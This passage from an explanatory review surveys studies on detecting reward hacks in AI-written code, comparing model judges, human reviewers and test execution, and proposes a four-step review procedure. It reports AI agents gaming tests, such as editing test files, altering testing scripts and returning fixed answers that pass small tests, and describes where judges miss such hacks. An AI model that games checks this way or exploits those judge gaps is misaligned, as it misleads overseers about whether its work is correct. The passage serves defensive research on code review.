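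A GPT-5 judge read the problem and the final program but did not run it. It missed 2 of the 12 hacks and partial solutions in programs from two of the agents and wrongly flagged about 1% of the remaining programs. Both misses were on a problem that had an incorrect test, which the judge could not see.

These results can't show how often people and automatic checks both miss the same problem. The researchers fully reviewed only 27 cases, nearly all because an automatic check had flagged them, and spot-checked some of the rest. If a program fooled both the tests and the judge, the researchers would usually have counted it as legitimate without looking at it.

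The human labels in a newer dataset are not fully independent either. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 173,561 records of a small model, Qwen3-8B, solving programming problems. GPT-5.4 labelled most of them for shortcuts after seeing the code, the tests and the results of running them. Human auditors checked 305 records with help from a language model and agreed with 97% of the labels. The labels also include 150 shortcuts in programs that passed a hidden set of tests. The hidden tests alone would not have flagged these programs, though some may still be correct.

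For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had a model write 517 realistic coding sessions, about half with a reward hack, and asked software engineers to confirm them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of 45% on single sessions and 63% when it could compare several. People reportedly did well even on hacks that models found difficult. However, the dataset contained only sessions that the engineers had accepted, which favours people in the comparison.

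Model judges sometimes called a session clean because the user had accepted the result, or because the agent had openly described what it was doing. When a judge relied on the user's acceptance, it repeated the user's mistake. A team that shows its reviewer's approval to a model judge could make the judge's errors depend on the reviewer's in the same way.

Adding a second model as a judge may not help much. The three best judges agreed with one another on 90.9% of verdicts, about as often as a single judge agreed with itself on a second run (90.1%). Judges also agree when they are all correct, so these figures overstate how many errors they share.

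A judge's accuracy on one kind of code may not carry over to another. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,021 examples from several datasets, and the best reached 93% accuracy. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long sessions in which an agent used tools, and the share of hacks they caught fell by about 25 to 28 points. Those sessions also differed in other ways, including the types of hack they contained.

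*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) also used human review alongside tests. The researchers inspected 212 model-written changes to open-source projects by hand, tracing the code on inputs that triggered the original bug or used the new feature. They found that a high test pass rate did not guarantee correct code. They could compare each change with a human-written version, which a reviewer of new code usually can't do.

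### Model judges with and without execution

Model judges that only read code can accept few faulty programs, but those that do often reject many correct ones. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short functions met their descriptions. Depending on the benchmark and the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 0.6% to 6.9% of the faulty functions and rejected 26% to 62% of the correct ones. Most of the faults had been planted and may have been easier to spot than the mistakes models make by themselves. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, an earlier study, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong implementations, which came from language models. GPT-4-turbo is now an old model, so the lower acceptance rate in the newer study may reflect better judges, easier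 faults or both.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison, using one pool of 1,560 correct and 904 wrong solutions. Models that read the solutions had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90. The models also wrote test suites from the task descriptions, and the researchers ran those tests on the same solutions.

| Method | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
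|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the code (Jin and Chen) | 0.6–6.9% | 26–62% |
| Researchers run model-written tests (*Judging Is Not Enumerating*) | 0.2–6% | 58–81% |

The rows come from different programs and models, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of execution. The F1 scores don't show it either, because they combine false acceptances and false rejections. Many of the false rejections in the bottom row seem to come from faulty test suites, since suites that accepted a known correct solution rejected at most 5% of the other correct ones. A reviewer who has a trusted program for the task should therefore run the tests on that program first.

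A model's reading of a program can be better evidence that the program is correct than a run without errors. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested programs in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. On one benchmark, only 33% of GLM-5.3's programs that ran without error gave the right result. On another, a model judge with written criteria accepted 38 programs from three models on tasks with a definite answer, and 36 were right. The benchmarks had different tasks, but the first result shows that a reviewer learns little from the absence of an error message.

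### The missing comparison group

None of the experiments described so far randomly assigned people either to read model-written code or to run it. Everyone could run the code in Wen and colleagues' experiment and in Ferdowsi and colleagues', while METR's maintainers had no tests to run. Zhuo and colleagues cite three earlier studies for the claim that people often misjudge code they have not run, but two of them date from 1990 and 2008, long before models could write useful programs. Even if the claim holds for newer code, it doesn't show how much running the code would help.

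Running the code may expose a fault that the reviewer overlooked while reading, but a few easy tests that pass may also reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have kept reading. Without a comparison group that only reads the code, we can't tell how often running it corrects a verdict, how often it makes one wrong, or whether it changes the correlation between the reviewer's errors and the verifier's misses.

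A suitable experiment would have three groups of reviewers: one that only reads the code, one that runs it on inputs the reviewers choose, and one that also gets the model's tests. All would judge the same programs. Half of the wrong programs would have passed an automatic verifier and half would have failed it, with correct programs mixed in to measure how often reviewers reject correct code. If a group missed many more of the wrong programs that had passed than of those that had failed, its errors would overlap with the verifier's.

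The experiment would need about 160 verdicts on wrong programs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 30% and 45%. At ten minutes per verdict, that is about 27 hours of work per group, not counting the time spent reviewing correct programs. It would need more verdicts if each person gave several, because one person's mistakes tend to be alike.

### A review procedure

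The sources of shared error suggest four steps. No experiment described here tested all four together on people, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Shared error it should reduce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write down expected outputs before seeing the model's | Reliance on the model's answers | Gozel tested a version on model judges, with mixed results |
| Choose new inputs after the model has finished | Obvious or stored test cases | Held-out tests exposed faults in several studies, but people did not choose the inputs |
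| Rerun in a clean environment with the original tests | Altered tests and leftover files | No direct test of its effect on reviewers |
| Read the code that no test reached | Gaps in the chosen inputs | No direct test; reading has found partial solutions that passed every test |

Gozel's version of the first step had the judge write its own solution before seeing any candidates. On the interval task, the number of candidates that scored highly but failed the held-out tests fell from 90 in one run and 93 in the other to zero in both. On a task about reading durations such as hours and minutes, that number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution accepted malformed input. The success on the interval task involved some luck, since Opus had solved it in only one of three separate attempts. The experiment had one author and four small tasks, and only these two tasks showed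 any effect.

A person who writes down an answer first has the same limitation. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, for example, participants gave wrong answers for the list [1, 2, 4, 6]. Starting with an example whose answer is already known, such as one from the client, therefore helps check that the reviewer has understood the task.

New inputs should come from a different source than the old tests. The partial solutions in Gabor and colleagues' study passed the held-out tests because those tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. A reviewer can write an input generator from the specification and pick its random seed after the model submits its code.

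For the clean rerun, the reviewer should fetch the submitted code and restore the original tests. In the HACKTRACE test records where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the sessions labelled as shortcuts had changed them. A rerun can also clear a suspicious program. In one of Gabor and colleagues' cases, an agent edited the testing script, but its program was correct and passed the original script too.

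The reviewer reads the code last so that the model's comments can't influence the expected answers. A coverage tool can list the lines that no test has run. Some of the partial solutions that Gabor and colleagues describe solve small inputs correctly but return a fixed answer for large ones. If every test uses a small input, the tool will list the line that returns the fixed answer. It won't reveal a fault like the one in the letter-pair function, where a passing test can run every line.

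### The cost of reviewing every change

Few teams could follow all four steps for every change a model writes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double its engineers' output of code changes. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. Total changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

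Automatic review took over much of the work. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A reviewer can run code carefully and approve it without comment, so the drop in comments doesn't prove that people checked less thoroughly. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

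The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the reversal rate misses many defects. It is especially weak evidence about shared errors, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem.

Reviewing 44.3 changes per developer each month would take about 7.4 hours at ten minutes per change, the time limit in Wen and colleagues' experiment. At 30 minutes per change, which is only a guess for the full procedure, it would take 22 hours. The median change has also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

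Reviewers could save time by applying the full procedure only to a random sample of changes that have passed automatic review. Checking one in twenty would take about an hour per developer each month at 30 minutes per change. If the procedure finds no faults in 100 sampled changes, the 3/n rule used earlier for fuzzing gives an upper limit of about 3% on the share of passing changes with a fault it can find. Sampling can't catch faults in the changes it skips, so code that handles passwords or payments would still need a full review every time.
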